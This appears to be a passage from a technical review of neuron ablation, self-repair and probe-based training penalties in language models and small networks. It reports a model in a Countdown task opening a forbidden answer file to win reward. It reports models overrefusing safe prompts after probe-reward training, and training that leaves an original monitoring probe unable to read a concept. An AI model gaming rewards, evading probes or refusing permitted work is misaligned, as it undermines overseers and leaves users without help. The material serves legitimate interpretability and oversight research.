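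### Reading a concept from random neurons

Masking part of a layer measures redundancy more directly. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* did this with ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier trained on ImageNet. For other image datasets, the paper compared new classifiers trained on random subsets of a layer's neurons with classifiers trained on the whole layer, averaging the subset results over five random choices of neurons.

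One proposal is that learned features are spread throughout a layer, so that many random subsets of its neurons, if large enough, perform about as well as the full layer on a variety of tasks. The amount of redundancy depended on the dataset and was much higher in a version of ResNet50 trained to resist deliberately altered inputs.

This test distinguishes between cases that INLP confuses. The table applies both to the four-unit layers described earlier.

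| What the four units hold | Rounds of INLP | Accuracy from any two units |
|---|---|---|
| Four exact copies of S | 1 | 100% |
| S spread over units of equal size | 1 | 75% |
| S spread over units multiplied by 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 4 | 75% |

The first layer is the only one with true spare copies, and the only one where two units predict the background as well as all four. Rescaling the units doesn't affect the result, but rotating the activations would, because a rotation can gather S into a single unit, which a random half of the layer would miss half the time. This dependence on rotation is less of a problem here than for INLP, since developers often penalise or switch off individual neurons, and the test measures how much information the remaining neurons would keep.

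However, a classifier for a whole dataset can use many features, so a small subset may still do well overall after losing one of those features. To measure how redundant the background is in a Waterbirds classifier, researchers would have to train background probes on the random subsets, using pictures in which the bird and the background don't always match.

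## Experiments that remove neurons or attention heads

A new classifier trained on a random subset of a layer's neurons can often do well, but the later layers of a damaged network still have the weights they learned when every neuron was working. Some researchers remove neurons and then retrain the network, which lets it relearn what it lost. Others switch off a neuron or attention head and leave the weights alone, which shows how far the rest of the network can make up for the loss without retraining.

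### Pruning place-name neurons and retraining

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, removed neurons from the language models DistilBERT (66 million weights), DistilGPT2 (82 million) and GPT-2, then retrained the models. The paper gives GPT-2's size as 1.5 billion weights but reports results for only 12 layers, which fits a much smaller version.

The researchers first fine-tuned each model to label the names of people, places, organisations and other entities, using three passes through about 15,000 sentences. To find the neurons that responded to place names, they took other sentences with labelled words and calculated, for each neuron,

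|average activation on place names − average activation on other words|.

They ranked all the model's neurons by this difference and pruned the top half by setting their weights to zero. Then they trained the model on the original task for eight more passes.

The table shows the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the proportion of a model's labels that are correct with the proportion of the real names it finds.

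| Model and test | Before pruning | After pruning | After 2 passes | After 8 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, all names | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilBERT, place names only | 0.959 | 0.049 | 0.941 | 0.955 |
| DistilGPT2, all names | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, all names, random half pruned | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT regained about 98% of its lost score in two passes. When Lo and colleagues pruned the neurons for people's names instead, the model's score on those names fell from 0.965 to 0.020, then recovered to 0.949.

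The pruning was not very selective, however. DistilBERT lost almost all its ability to label names of any kind. In DistilGPT2, removing a random half of the neurons did more damage than removing the half that responded most to place names, the opposite of what we would expect if the task depended mainly on the place-name neurons. DistilGPT2 also ended with a higher score than it had before pruning, so part of the improvement probably came from ordinary training that the first three passes had left unfinished.

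The quick recovery doesn't show that a trace of the concept survived either. The training sentences contain more than 7,000 labelled place names, so the model can learn the concept directly from them. DistilBERT also needed only three passes to reach 0.937 originally, starting from a model with no training in labelling names.

### Where the concept reappeared

To track the concept, Lo and colleagues gave each neuron a saliency score based on its position in the ranking, with 1 for the neurons that responded most distinctively to place names. Before pruning, DistilBERT's last layer held 22.1% of the neurons with a saliency above 0.5. After retraining, it held 9.0%, and layer 4's share had risen from 13.5% to 20.1%. In GPT-2, the high-scoring neurons spread more evenly across the layers. The researchers concluded that the concept had moved from later layers to earlier ones.

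Saliency ranks neurons by how strongly they respond to place names, but it does not measure how much of the concept has returned. The scores are relative, so about half of the neurons score above 0.5 even in a network that has no representation of places. If the ranking still includes the pruned neurons, they fall to the bottom because their activations are zero. The remaining neurons then fill the top half, with an average saliency of 0.75, whether or not they have relearned the concept. In the experiment on people's names, the average saliency in DistilBERT's last four layers after retraining was between 0.76 and 0.87, not far above 0.75.

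The evidence for a move between layers is also weak in DistilGPT2, because the paper contains two conflicting breakdowns of the unpruned model. In one, 25.8% of the high-scoring neurons are in the last layer, and this share falls to 7.8% after concept pruning and retraining. In the other, the share rises from 7.0% to 28.3% after random pruning and retraining. One breakdown may have its columns reversed. If so, both kinds of pruning changed the last layer's share in the same direction, and the change was not specific to removing place names.

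Lo and colleagues also asked whether the neurons that took on the concept had previously represented something similar. For each neuron, they found the five words that activated it most before pruning and the five that activated it most after retraining. They converted the words to word vectors, averaged each set of five, and calculated the cosine between the two averages. They treated a cosine above 0.5 as a meaningful relationship.

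In DistilBERT, neurons with high saliency for place names after retraining tended to have high similarity scores too. One neuron's top words had included "Bronze" and "Egyptian", and after retraining they included both again, along with "Maltese" and "Malaysian". The researchers suggest that such neurons were primed to relearn the concept and came to represent a mixture of old and new concepts. Another neuron's top words changed from surnames such as "Wilcox" and "Navarro" to places such as "Congo" and "Delhi". But the top words of a third, which was among the most salient after two passes, changed from "Homer", "Says" and three numbers to words including "Lumpur" and "Hampshire".

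The similarity score compares each neuron before and after retraining, so a neuron that hardly changed scores close to 1. In DistilGPT2, most neurons scored above 0.5 regardless of how strongly they responded to places. In the experiment on people's names, the average similarity in DistilBERT was 0.925 in layer 0 but only 0.043 in layer 6, where saliency was highest. Lo and colleagues warn that the relationship between similarity and saliency is unclear. Their results suggest that some neurons tend to take on related concepts, but they don't show that a neuron's earlier concept caused it to relearn the removed one.

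### Switching off a component without retraining

In a language model, each attention head and each layer of neurons adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The model normalises the final total and uses it to compute a score, or logit, for every possible next word. Researchers can therefore calculate how much a component adds directly to the logit of the correct word, which they call its direct effect.

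Switching off an attention head often lowers the logit by less than the head's direct effect, because other parts of the network's computation change too. Researchers call the difference self-repair. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and switching it off lowers the logit by 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

Self-repair happens within a single forward pass, the calculation that turns one input into one output. A forward pass doesn't change any weights, so if researchers switch the head back on and run the same sentence again, they get the original output. Self-repair therefore can't be relearning, and whatever reduced the damage must have been in the weights already.

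McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied self-repair in a 7-billion-weight version of the language model Chinchilla. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output for a different prompt. When they did this to an attention layer, a later attention layer often added more to the logit of the model's preferred answer. Late layers of neurons, which normally lower that logit, also lowered it less.

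These responses restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle of the network, where they were strongest. An earlier study had suggested that self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that switches off random units, but this model was trained without dropout.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) switched off individual attention heads and tested the models on ordinary text instead of selected facts. They found self-repair in several model families, mainly in the later layers, but the repair was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model gave the correct word a higher logit without the head. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect had no clear relationship to the change in the logit.

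### What makes up for the missing component

Part of the repair comes from normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Switching off a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the correct word has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the remaining contributions grow by 2%. The logit becomes 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5.

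Rushing and Nanda estimated that in many layers this makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat the figure as a rough indication because they counted only the 2% of words where the head had the largest direct effect, and capped each percentage between 0 and 100.

Another part of the repair comes from reduced suppression. Some components lower the logit of whatever word the earlier layers favour. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Switching off the head also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. They found that a few neurons often accounted for much of this effect, but that the neurons differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten contributors to the repair for more than 16% of the words tested.

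The third mechanism is a backup head, which does more of another head's job when that head is removed. The best-known case is in GPT-2 small, where name-mover heads copy "Mary" to the output to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that switching off the three main name-mover heads reduces the margin (the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John") by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. Switching off the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

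The same amount of self-repair can have different implications for a penalty. In the suppression example, self-repair is 70%, yet the head and the neuron together contribute 0.3x before the ablation and nothing after it. Suppose instead that a backup head adds nothing while the main head adds x, and adds 0.7x when the main head is off. Self-repair is again 70%, but 70% of the original contribution also survives. Only the backup gives the network another way to use the feature, like the spare copies in the earlier calculations. The 70% that McGrath and colleagues measured combines reduced suppression with extra contributions from other attention layers, so it overstates how much of the function has a spare copy.

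A backup head may also contribute nothing while the main heads work, so switching it off alone changes nothing and it looks irrelevant. Gong and colleagues therefore measured the effect of switching off each head twice, once with the main name-movers working and once without them, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. This ranking identified the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact network. When they instead removed other groups of three heads whose removal caused similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40. A penalty on every head that looks important in an intact network could therefore miss these backups.

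### Whether backups switch on or were active all along

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that components described as backups always respond to the signal from the earlier component, rather than switching on after damage. They say that removing the signal only reveals this response.

They tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, which had to judge statements as true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the model's judgement. Instead of just switching these neurons off, they varied the signal continuously. A signal strength λ of 1 is the neuron's normal value, 0 is halfway between its values for the true and false versions of the statement, and −1 is its value for the opposite version. They then measured how much a later component contributed to the correct judgement, and fitted

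contribution = a + γλ,

where a and γ are constants for that component. (They allowed a to differ between true and false statements.) A negative γ means that the component opposes the earlier signal.

For example, if a = 0.5 and γ = −0.5, the component contributes nothing at full signal, 0.25 at half signal and 0.5 with no signal. An ordinary ablation would compare only the first and last values, so the component would seem to have switched on. A component that really switched on would stay near zero until the signal became weak enough.

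Of the 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at two intermediate strengths fairly well. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the researchers could test on the name task followed the same pattern, all with negative slopes.

This is good evidence against a sudden switch in the components tested, but in the four larger models Ahmad and colleagues studied only one task and selected components for their connection to words about truth and falsity. They also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the changes they checked. This doesn't directly contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because that figure is a share of a head's direct effect. Ahmad and colleagues replaced the value of one or two neurons with a value from a similar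 sentence, which may change the size of the residual stream much less than replacing a whole head's output.

If silencing one head automatically increases another's contribution, the task loss rises less, which helps the network satisfy a penalty. This is true whether the second head was dormant or already active.

### Self-repair in larger models

Self-repair also appears in newer models. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) reports a form of it in Gemma-2, Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5 models with 1 to 3 billion weights. There it occurs between attention scores, the numbers that set how much one word draws on another. But how much of the damage a network repairs can vary greatly with its size.

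*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) measured how much six Pythia models make up for removed attention heads on the name task. The models differ in size but share the same training data. The researchers removed enough heads from each to take away 0.5 logits of direct effect. The smallest model, with 410 million weights, made up for about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost. The largest, with 12 billion weights, made up for only about 0.12.

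A second experiment removed about 0.8 logits and then prevented some of the remaining heads from responding by holding them at the outputs they gave before the removal. The suppressing heads in the table normally lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict.

| Weights in the model | Direct effect removed | Fall in margin | Fall with backup heads held | Fall with backup and suppressing heads held |
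|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

A negative fall means the margin rose. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, holding the heads fixed also reduced the amount of direct effect removed to 0.71, so that model's last two figures are not fully comparable with the others.

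In the two smallest models, holding the backup heads fixed made little difference, but also holding the suppressing heads fixed exposed most of the damage. Much of the repair in these models therefore seems to have come from reduced suppression. The largest models suppress the right name less, so they have less suppression to lose. In the 12-billion model, holding the backup heads fixed increased the fall by 0.30, so these heads still protected the output, even though the total repair was small. The researchers held one backup head fixed in the 1-billion model and 34 in the 12-billion one. They suggest that some changes may cancel out when so many heads respond, but they have not tested this.

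The trend also appeared in OPT, another family of models. This means that neither Chinchilla's 70% nor the strong repair in small models is a safe estimate for a larger model. The 70% figure could still be right, because it came from a different task and from removing whole layers.

### Switching off features instead of neurons

A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers also switch off features found by sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of features, with only a few active at a time. To switch off a feature, researchers subtract its contribution from the activations and run the later layers on the result.

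*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) tested features that language models use when they learn a task from examples in the prompt. In one case, switching off nine features at the end of the prompt reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Switching off nine other features that were similarly active left it at 93.6% on average. The rest of the network did not make up for losing the first nine. In other tests, accuracy fell by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points, depending on the task and the type of autoencoder.

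A small fall is harder to interpret, because another feature may still represent the concept in the activations. *SAEBench* (2025) describes a problem called feature absorption. For example, a feature for words starting with S might be active on 95% of those words but inactive on the other 5%, where a more specific feature is active instead. Switching off the main feature would not affect that 5%. This could look like self-repair, even though no later component has changed its response.

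The choice of autoencoder matters too. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that the features of autoencoders with different random starting weights overlapped only partly, and overlapped less when the autoencoders had more features. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) points out that one autoencoder may split a feature that another keeps whole, so the equivalent ablation may require removing several features.

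Switching off a feature can also leave part of the concept behind because an autoencoder never rebuilds the activations perfectly. The experiment with nine features added the autoencoder's error back after the edit, which keeps the error from harming the model but also preserves any trace of the feature that the error contains. McGrath and colleagues asked whether features also show a Hydra effect. Researchers can't tell from accuracy alone and would have to compare each feature's direct effect on the logit with the actual change when it is switched off, as they do for heads.

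### Separating spare capacity from new learning

Self-repair uses only the weights a network already has. Recovery after retraining can draw on the same spare capacity, but it can also come from new learning, and Lo and colleagues' scores don't separate the two. The surviving neurons may have held information about places even when the score was low straight after pruning. DistilBERT's later layers had learned to work with twice as many neurons, so they may have been unable to use that information until retraining adjusted them.

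A probe fitted to the surviving neurons straight after pruning would test this. So would freezing those neurons and retraining only the final step that assigns the labels. If the score recovered, the information must have been in the last layer already. If it didn't, the information could still be in an earlier layer, or in a form that the final step can't use.

Retraining can also change how well a network repairs itself. In an initial investigation, *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 on the name task and repeatedly measured the self-repair of one name-mover head. Self-repair grew steadily with training until an abrupt change. A retrained network may therefore lose less performance when a head is removed partly because training has strengthened the head's backups, so researchers should measure self-repair before and after retraining.

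Researchers again need a control network that never learned the concept, this time with the same neurons removed, to find out how much of the recovery is new learning. This control is hard to build for DistilBERT because its original training text is full of place names, and the developers would have to repeat that training without them. Building one would be much easier with a small network trained from scratch, where researchers control every example.

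## Experiments that penalise a concept inside a network

Samanta and colleagues had this kind of control over their small networks because they generated every input themselves. Each of the 16 inputs is a feature that is present one time in ten, with a size between 0.2 and 1. In symbols, the network turns the inputs x into four numbers h, and those into the outputs x̂:

h = Ex, x̂ = ReLU(Uh + b).

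Because the researchers knew what every weight did, they could compare the best response to a penalty on one output with what training produced.

### Why the best response is to divide by 17

Let t be the true size of the penalised feature and y the network's output for it. The part of the loss that depends on this output is

(1/16)(y − t)² + y².

The first term is the output's share of the average reconstruction error, and the second is the penalty. Multiplying by 16 and completing the square gives

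(y − t)² + 16y² = 17(y − t/17)² + (16/17)t².

Only the first term on the right depends on y, so the best output is t/17.

The network can't output exactly t/17, because 16 features share four numbers and it can't recover t perfectly from them. The penalty still divides the best output by 17. If we write the output as y = g/17, then (y − t/17)² = (g − t)²/289, so the best g is whatever the network would have output without the penalty. Since ReLU(z/17) = ReLU(z)/17, the network can produce this output by dividing the feature's weights in U and its bias by 17, which leaves the ranking of the inputs unchanged.

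Training did more than scale the output down. In 100 networks with the compression step held fixed, the output's average AUROC after the penalty was 0.505, about chance. Many of the outputs were zero on almost every input. Once Uh + b is negative for every input, ReLU always returns zero and the gradient is zero too, so the output can stay at zero even though the scaled-down version has a lower loss. In 30 networks, cutting the learning rate tenfold left an output that still detected 22.7% of the inputs containing the feature, compared with 0.7% at the normal rate. That may only mean that the slower training had not finished.

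Restoring the output's bias, which had a similar effect in the smaller set, raised the average AUROC in the 100 networks to 0.815. The output then detected 35.5% of the inputs containing the feature and gave false alarms on 1.1% of the others. The recovery was incomplete, but it required changing only one number per network, because the penalty had left a useful score hidden below zero.

A larger output isn't enough to show that a feature has come back. In these networks, a second feature lies in the opposite direction to the penalised one. Suppose the bias is −1. An input containing the penalised feature at size 0.5 might give −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, and one containing the opposite feature might give −1 − 0.5 = −1.5. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value turns these into 0.5 and 1.5, so the opposite feature produces the larger output. When Samanta and colleagues made this change, the output grew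 and its AUROC fell to 0.159, far below chance.

The result also depends on the activation function. With GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that lets small negative values through, the penalty reduced the output's typical size from 0.136 to 0.007, a factor of about 19. This is close to the predicted factor of 17, although the proof covers only ReLU. The AUROC barely changed, from 0.853 to 0.851.

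### When the compression step can change

Restoring the bias works only if the four numbers still encode the feature in the same way. Samanta and colleagues tested this by also letting the penalty change the compression step E, at different learning rates. The table shows averages over 30 networks.

| Learning rate of the compression step, relative to the output step | Length of the feature's direction | AUROC of a new linear probe |
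|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed) | 0.200 | 0.867 |
| 0.01 | 0.162 | 0.806 |
| 0.1 | 0.013 | 0.528 |
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.511 |
| Trainable, but with no penalty | 0.341 | 0.784 |

At equal learning rates, restoring the bias gave an AUROC of only 0.501. The decision-tree probe still found a faint trace, but its score fell from 0.931 before the penalty to 0.722 after it.

As the last row shows, further training lowered the linear probe's score even without a penalty, though much less. The penalty seems to have had most of its effect indirectly. When the researchers trained only the penalised output, the feature's direction kept most of its length, at 0.176, and a new linear probe scored 0.882. Training the other 15 outputs made the direction nearly vanish, through the interference described earlier. Reconstructing the feature probably protects it from this interference until the penalty removes that protection.

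An extra trainable layer makes the outcome harder to predict, and language models have dozens of such layers. Samanta and colleagues put one between a fixed compression step and the output. The penalty reduced the AUROC from 0.787 to 0.509, and restoring the output's bias raised it only to 0.538. Restoring the output's weights as well raised it to 0.688, which is still below 0.787, so part of the change was in the added layer.

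### Penalising what a probe can read

In a larger network, researchers don't know in advance which weights carry a concept, so they often penalise whatever a classifier can read. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested an early version of this in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained a text classifier together with an adversary, a second classifier that learned to predict a demographic attribute of the writer from the first one's representations. They also trained the text classifier to make the adversary fail. By the end, the adversary did no better than chance, but a new classifier trained on the finished representations predicted the attribute substantially better than that. Updating a detector throughout training therefore doesn't guarantee that it will find everything.

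*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* instead examined whether a probe penalty changes what language models write. For the harmfulness experiments, the researchers used Mistral 7B, which had no safeguards, and Llama 3 8B, after removing its tendency to refuse. For honesty, they used Qwen3-14B.

At each training step, the model wrote answers to a few prompts and a probe scored the activations at every token. The score z is positive when the probe detects the unwanted property, and the penalty is

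max(0, 1 + z).

The penalty is zero once the score falls to −1. A second term in the loss kept the model's answers to ordinary prompts close to the original model's. The researchers compared fixed probes with probes that they refitted after every step, always using the same labelled answers.

With fixed probes, the penalty fell to zero, but the harmfulness of the answers stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fel and colleagues measured about 0.70 for the same two models before training, so the fixed probes may have had some effect. When they reproduced the method with a refitted linear probe, harmfulness fell much further, to 0.16 for Mistral and 0.19 for Llama. Updating the old probe at each step worked about as well as fitting a new one from scratch.

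Refitted probes also made Qwen3-14B more honest. On 100 prompts that pressured it to contradict its stated beliefs, its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, 0.70 with a group of non-linear probes and 0.75 with a group of linear ones. The last two scores are too close to separate with only 100 prompts. All three improved scores are probably a little high, because the researchers used the same prompts to choose the best stage of training.

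The harmfulness scores do not reflect the poor quality of many answers. When asked how to make a bomb, the trained Llama model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Outright refusals made up at most 1% of the answers from the selected models, and many answers were broken text, especially from Mistral. The penalty specified which activations to avoid but not what a good answer was. The honesty training did not have this side effect, and Qwen3-14B's answers stayed coherent.

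### The concept stays readable

After training, the researchers fitted new linear probes to the models and tested them on other labelled answers. The table shows the best AUROC from any layer.

| Model and concept | Before training | After training against one refitted linear probe | After training against 16 refitted non-linear probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
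| Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-14B, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The penalties changed the models' behaviour without making the concepts much harder for probes to detect. These results are compatible because the test answers came from an existing dataset rather than from the trained models, so the probes show that a model can still recognise harmful text when it reads it.

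However, the concept's direction seems to have moved. The refitted harmfulness probes turned by up to about 90 degrees during training. Probes for the same concept can also differ when the model hasn't changed, and Wehner and Fritz (2025) provide a rough comparison in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*. They trained ten toxicity probes on one layer of Gemma-3-1B, a small language model, using different sets of 500 answers. The average cosine between two probes was 0.25, an angle of about 76 degrees.

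Low cosines like this could come from redundancy, since many directions might detect toxicity about equally well, but they could also come from noise, so ten very different probes don't imply ten copies of toxicity. Suppose each probe is a mixture of one shared direction and independent random errors. If the average cosine between probes is 0.25, each probe has a cosine of 0.5 with the shared direction, and the average of all ten probes has a cosine of about 0.88 with it.

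The harmfulness probes should be less affected by this noise, because each refit used the same labelled answers, and the continually updated probes also started from their previous weights. Fel and colleagues found further evidence of movement in the average difference between activations for harmful and safe answers, which varies less from sample to sample than a probe does. When they trained against a probe, the direction of this difference turned by up to 62 degrees in Mistral and 58 in Llama.

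An old probe can still work after the direction separating harmful from safe answers has turned a long way. Suppose the two kinds of answer differ by (1, 0) before training and by (1, 1.2) after it. The direction has turned by 50 degrees, but a probe that reads the first coordinate still finds the same difference. Fel and colleagues saw something similar in Mistral with another training method. The direction turned by about 50 degrees, and the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.84.

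### Penalties and preferences in toxicity training

The task loss can also work directly against a probe penalty. Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B on 10,000 toxic comments from the internet. They added a penalty to the loss equal to λ times a fixed probe's estimate of the probability of toxicity, hoping the model would learn from the comments without becoming more toxic. They then counted how many of the model's replies to 100 toxic comments were toxic.

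| Training | Share of toxic replies | AUROC of the training probes | AUROC of newly trained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | | |
| Toxic comments, no penalty | 0.38 | 0.974 | 0.958 |
| Toxic comments, penalty from one probe | 0.35 | 0.942 | 0.973 |
| Toxic comments, penalty from ten probes in turn | 0.35 | 0.958 | 0.957 |

The penalty's apparent benefit is three replies in a hundred, which could easily be due to chance, since each share has a standard error of about five percentage points and the researchers trained only one model in each condition. Raising λ to 1,000 did not consistently reduce toxicity either. We would expect this if predicting toxic comments well requires the model to represent and produce toxic language, because the fixed probe would then penalise something that the rest of the loss rewards on nearly every example.

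Wehner and Fritz had more success when they used the probe to choose training examples. The model wrote five replies to each comment, and the researchers kept the two that the probe scored as least and most toxic. They then trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely and the other less likely. The share of toxic replies fell from 0.23 to 0.14 with one probe and 0.15 with ten.

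Using a text classifier instead of a probe to choose the replies reduced the share to 0.11. But the same classifier also judged the final replies, which gave this version an advantage. Wehner and Fritz noticed that new probes worked less well after training with the text classifier (AUROC 0.770) than after training with one probe (0.926) or ten (0.992). They suggest that choosing replies by their activations encourages the model to keep toxicity easy for probes to detect. Another possibility is that the few toxic replies left after training with the text classifier were borderline cases. With only one training run per method, we can't tell which explanation is right.

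The comparison also doesn't show that preferences are generally better than penalties. In the first experiment, the model had to imitate toxic comments. In the second, it learned from its own replies and a less toxic one was always available, so the task loss no longer favoured the unwanted feature.

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) found directions that promote toxic words in GPT-2 medium, then used DPO to make the model less toxic. The directions were still there after training, but the model had learned to bypass them. It kept its ability to produce toxic text but used it much less. This account would fit the high probe scores that Wehner and Fritz found after DPO, but they did not test whether the directions survived in their model.

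### Choosing the direction and keeping up with it

Penalties worked better on Waterbirds, where Fel and colleagues used paired pictures to measure the background direction. When they trained the whole network and recomputed the direction every 100 steps, penalties on the final representation raised accuracy on the worst group from 51.6% to between 93% and 97.7%.

The results depended on how often they recomputed the direction. The network's use of the background along the new direction dropped sharply just after each update, but it could grow again if the next update came late. With an update every 50 steps, accuracy on the worst group rose from about 85% to 95%. The right interval depends on the learning rate and on how much using the background could still reduce the error, since both affect how quickly the network relearns to use it.

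The choice of direction matters even when the representation can't change. With the network frozen below the penalised layer, penalising the average difference between water and land gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90%, while penalising the direction from a logistic probe trained on the same pictures gave about 80%. The two activations from the discussion of INLP, S + N and N, show why. The best probe for the background, S, has weights (1, −1), but changing the background moves the activations only along (1, 0).

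A direction that detects a feature well can be a poor one to penalise. Suppose the bird score has weights (a₁, a₂), so that it equals a₁S + (a₁ + a₂)N. Its dependence on the background is a₁. Penalising the direction (1, 0) pushes a₁ to zero, as the developers want. Penalising (1, −1), which detects the background well, only pushes a₁ and a₂ to be equal. Weights of (1, 1) satisfy that penalty but give a score of S + 2N, in which the background still has a weight of 1.

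Small changes to the penalty's formula can also determine whether the network stops using a feature or stops representing it. Let w be the score's sensitivity to the background direction and a the activation's projection on that direction. Fel and colleagues tested penalties including w² and w²a². The network can reduce w² only by lowering w, but it can also reduce w²a² by lowering a. Pictures with water and land backgrounds stayed apart in the final representation when the penalty was w². They merged within each type of bird when the penalty was w²a² with regular updates, and even a new non-linear probe could no longer detect the background from that representation.

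This is stronger evidence of removal than a failed linear probe, though earlier layers may still have represented the background. When Fel and colleagues applied the same penalties at an intermediate layer, the original probe kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 under every penalty, and worst-group accuracy was between 85.9% and 93.8%.

In the chest X-ray experiment, Fel and colleagues kept the image network fixed and trained only a linear classifier on top. Penalising one direction for chest drains closed most of the gap between 33.3% and the 56.0% achieved with balanced data, and penalising a set of eight directions worked better. In one version, a language model chose directions that seemed to mark something other than the disease, and several of the resulting classifiers matched or beat the one trained on balanced data.

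The additional directions may capture drains in different positions, or other misleading cues such as electrode leads and printed text. Either way, the classifier could use more than one direction to produce the same answers on the training data. The worst-group scores are imprecise because each group had only 25 test patients. One patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points, so a small lead over balanced training is weak evidence of a real improvement.

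### Rewards based on a probe

A probe can also affect training through a reward. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce responses that earn higher rewards. If researchers subtract a probe's score from the reward, the model learns to produce responses that score lower. If they also pass gradients through the score, training changes the activations that the probe reads, as in the harmfulness experiments with fixed and refitted probes.

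Fel and colleagues compared these options on Countdown, a game in which Qwen3.5-9B had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The exact target was in a file that the model was told not to open. At first, the model opened it in about 15% of attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised this to 100% within ten updates, because opening the file was an easy way to earn the full reward.

Subtracting the score of a probe for forbidden actions as a training penalty nearly stopped the model from opening a forbidden solution file within about ten updates. By the end of training, the model solved 96–98% of the problems without the file. Subtracting the projection on a random direction had no such effect, so the penalty worked because of what the probe's direction represented. The change carried over to chess puzzles that the model had not trained on, where it opened a forbidden solution file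 in at most 0.4% of attempts, compared with 30% before any training.

All versions of the penalty changed the behaviour. The original probe's accuracy at recognising forbidden actions fell from 98% to 57% when gradients passed through the score, where 50% is guessing, and stayed between 87% and 90% when they did not. A newly fitted linear probe reached 97–98% in every case. The model had stopped opening the file but could still represent the difference between allowed and forbidden actions.

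One option is to calculate the reward on a frozen copy of the model. The model being trained writes an answer, and the frozen copy reads it and supplies the activations for the probe. Training can then change the text but not the network that scores it. Goodfire reports that this method reduced a language model's false statements, kept working over billions of tokens of training, and left the probe able to detect such statements in the trained model. Its essay refers to forthcoming work for the evidence.

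Fel and colleagues, who also work at Goodfire, later tested a frozen copy on the two models trained for harmfulness. They used the average difference between harmful and safe answers as the direction, and the only reward was based on the probe.

| | Before training | Refitted probe, with gradients through its score | Reward from a frozen copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, Mistral | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
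| Harmfulness, Llama | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| AUROC of the original probe, Mistral | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of the original probe, Llama | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Safe prompts answered, Mistral | 98% | 98% | 80% |
| Safe prompts answered, Llama | 98% | 90% | 86% |

The frozen copy reduced harmful answers the most, but the models also refused more safe requests. With much longer training, the answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals. So neither a low score from the frozen copy nor a low probe penalty ensures a useful answer.

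Fel and colleagues got similar results when they calculated the reward on the current model, refitting the direction as it changed but not passing gradients through the score, so the results don't show that freezing the copy was essential. The original probe's AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.67 in Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama when they took a method based on the frozen copy and added a penalty whose gradients passed through the activations. Whether gradients take that route seems to matter more for the original probe than whether the scoring model is frozen. Each setting had only one training run, though, and the support for Goodfire's claim comes from its own researchers.

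### Do networks work around a projected gradient?

Goodfire does not describe an experiment to support its claim about the pirate example, but its essay does state a condition: the data must require the model to learn the concept.

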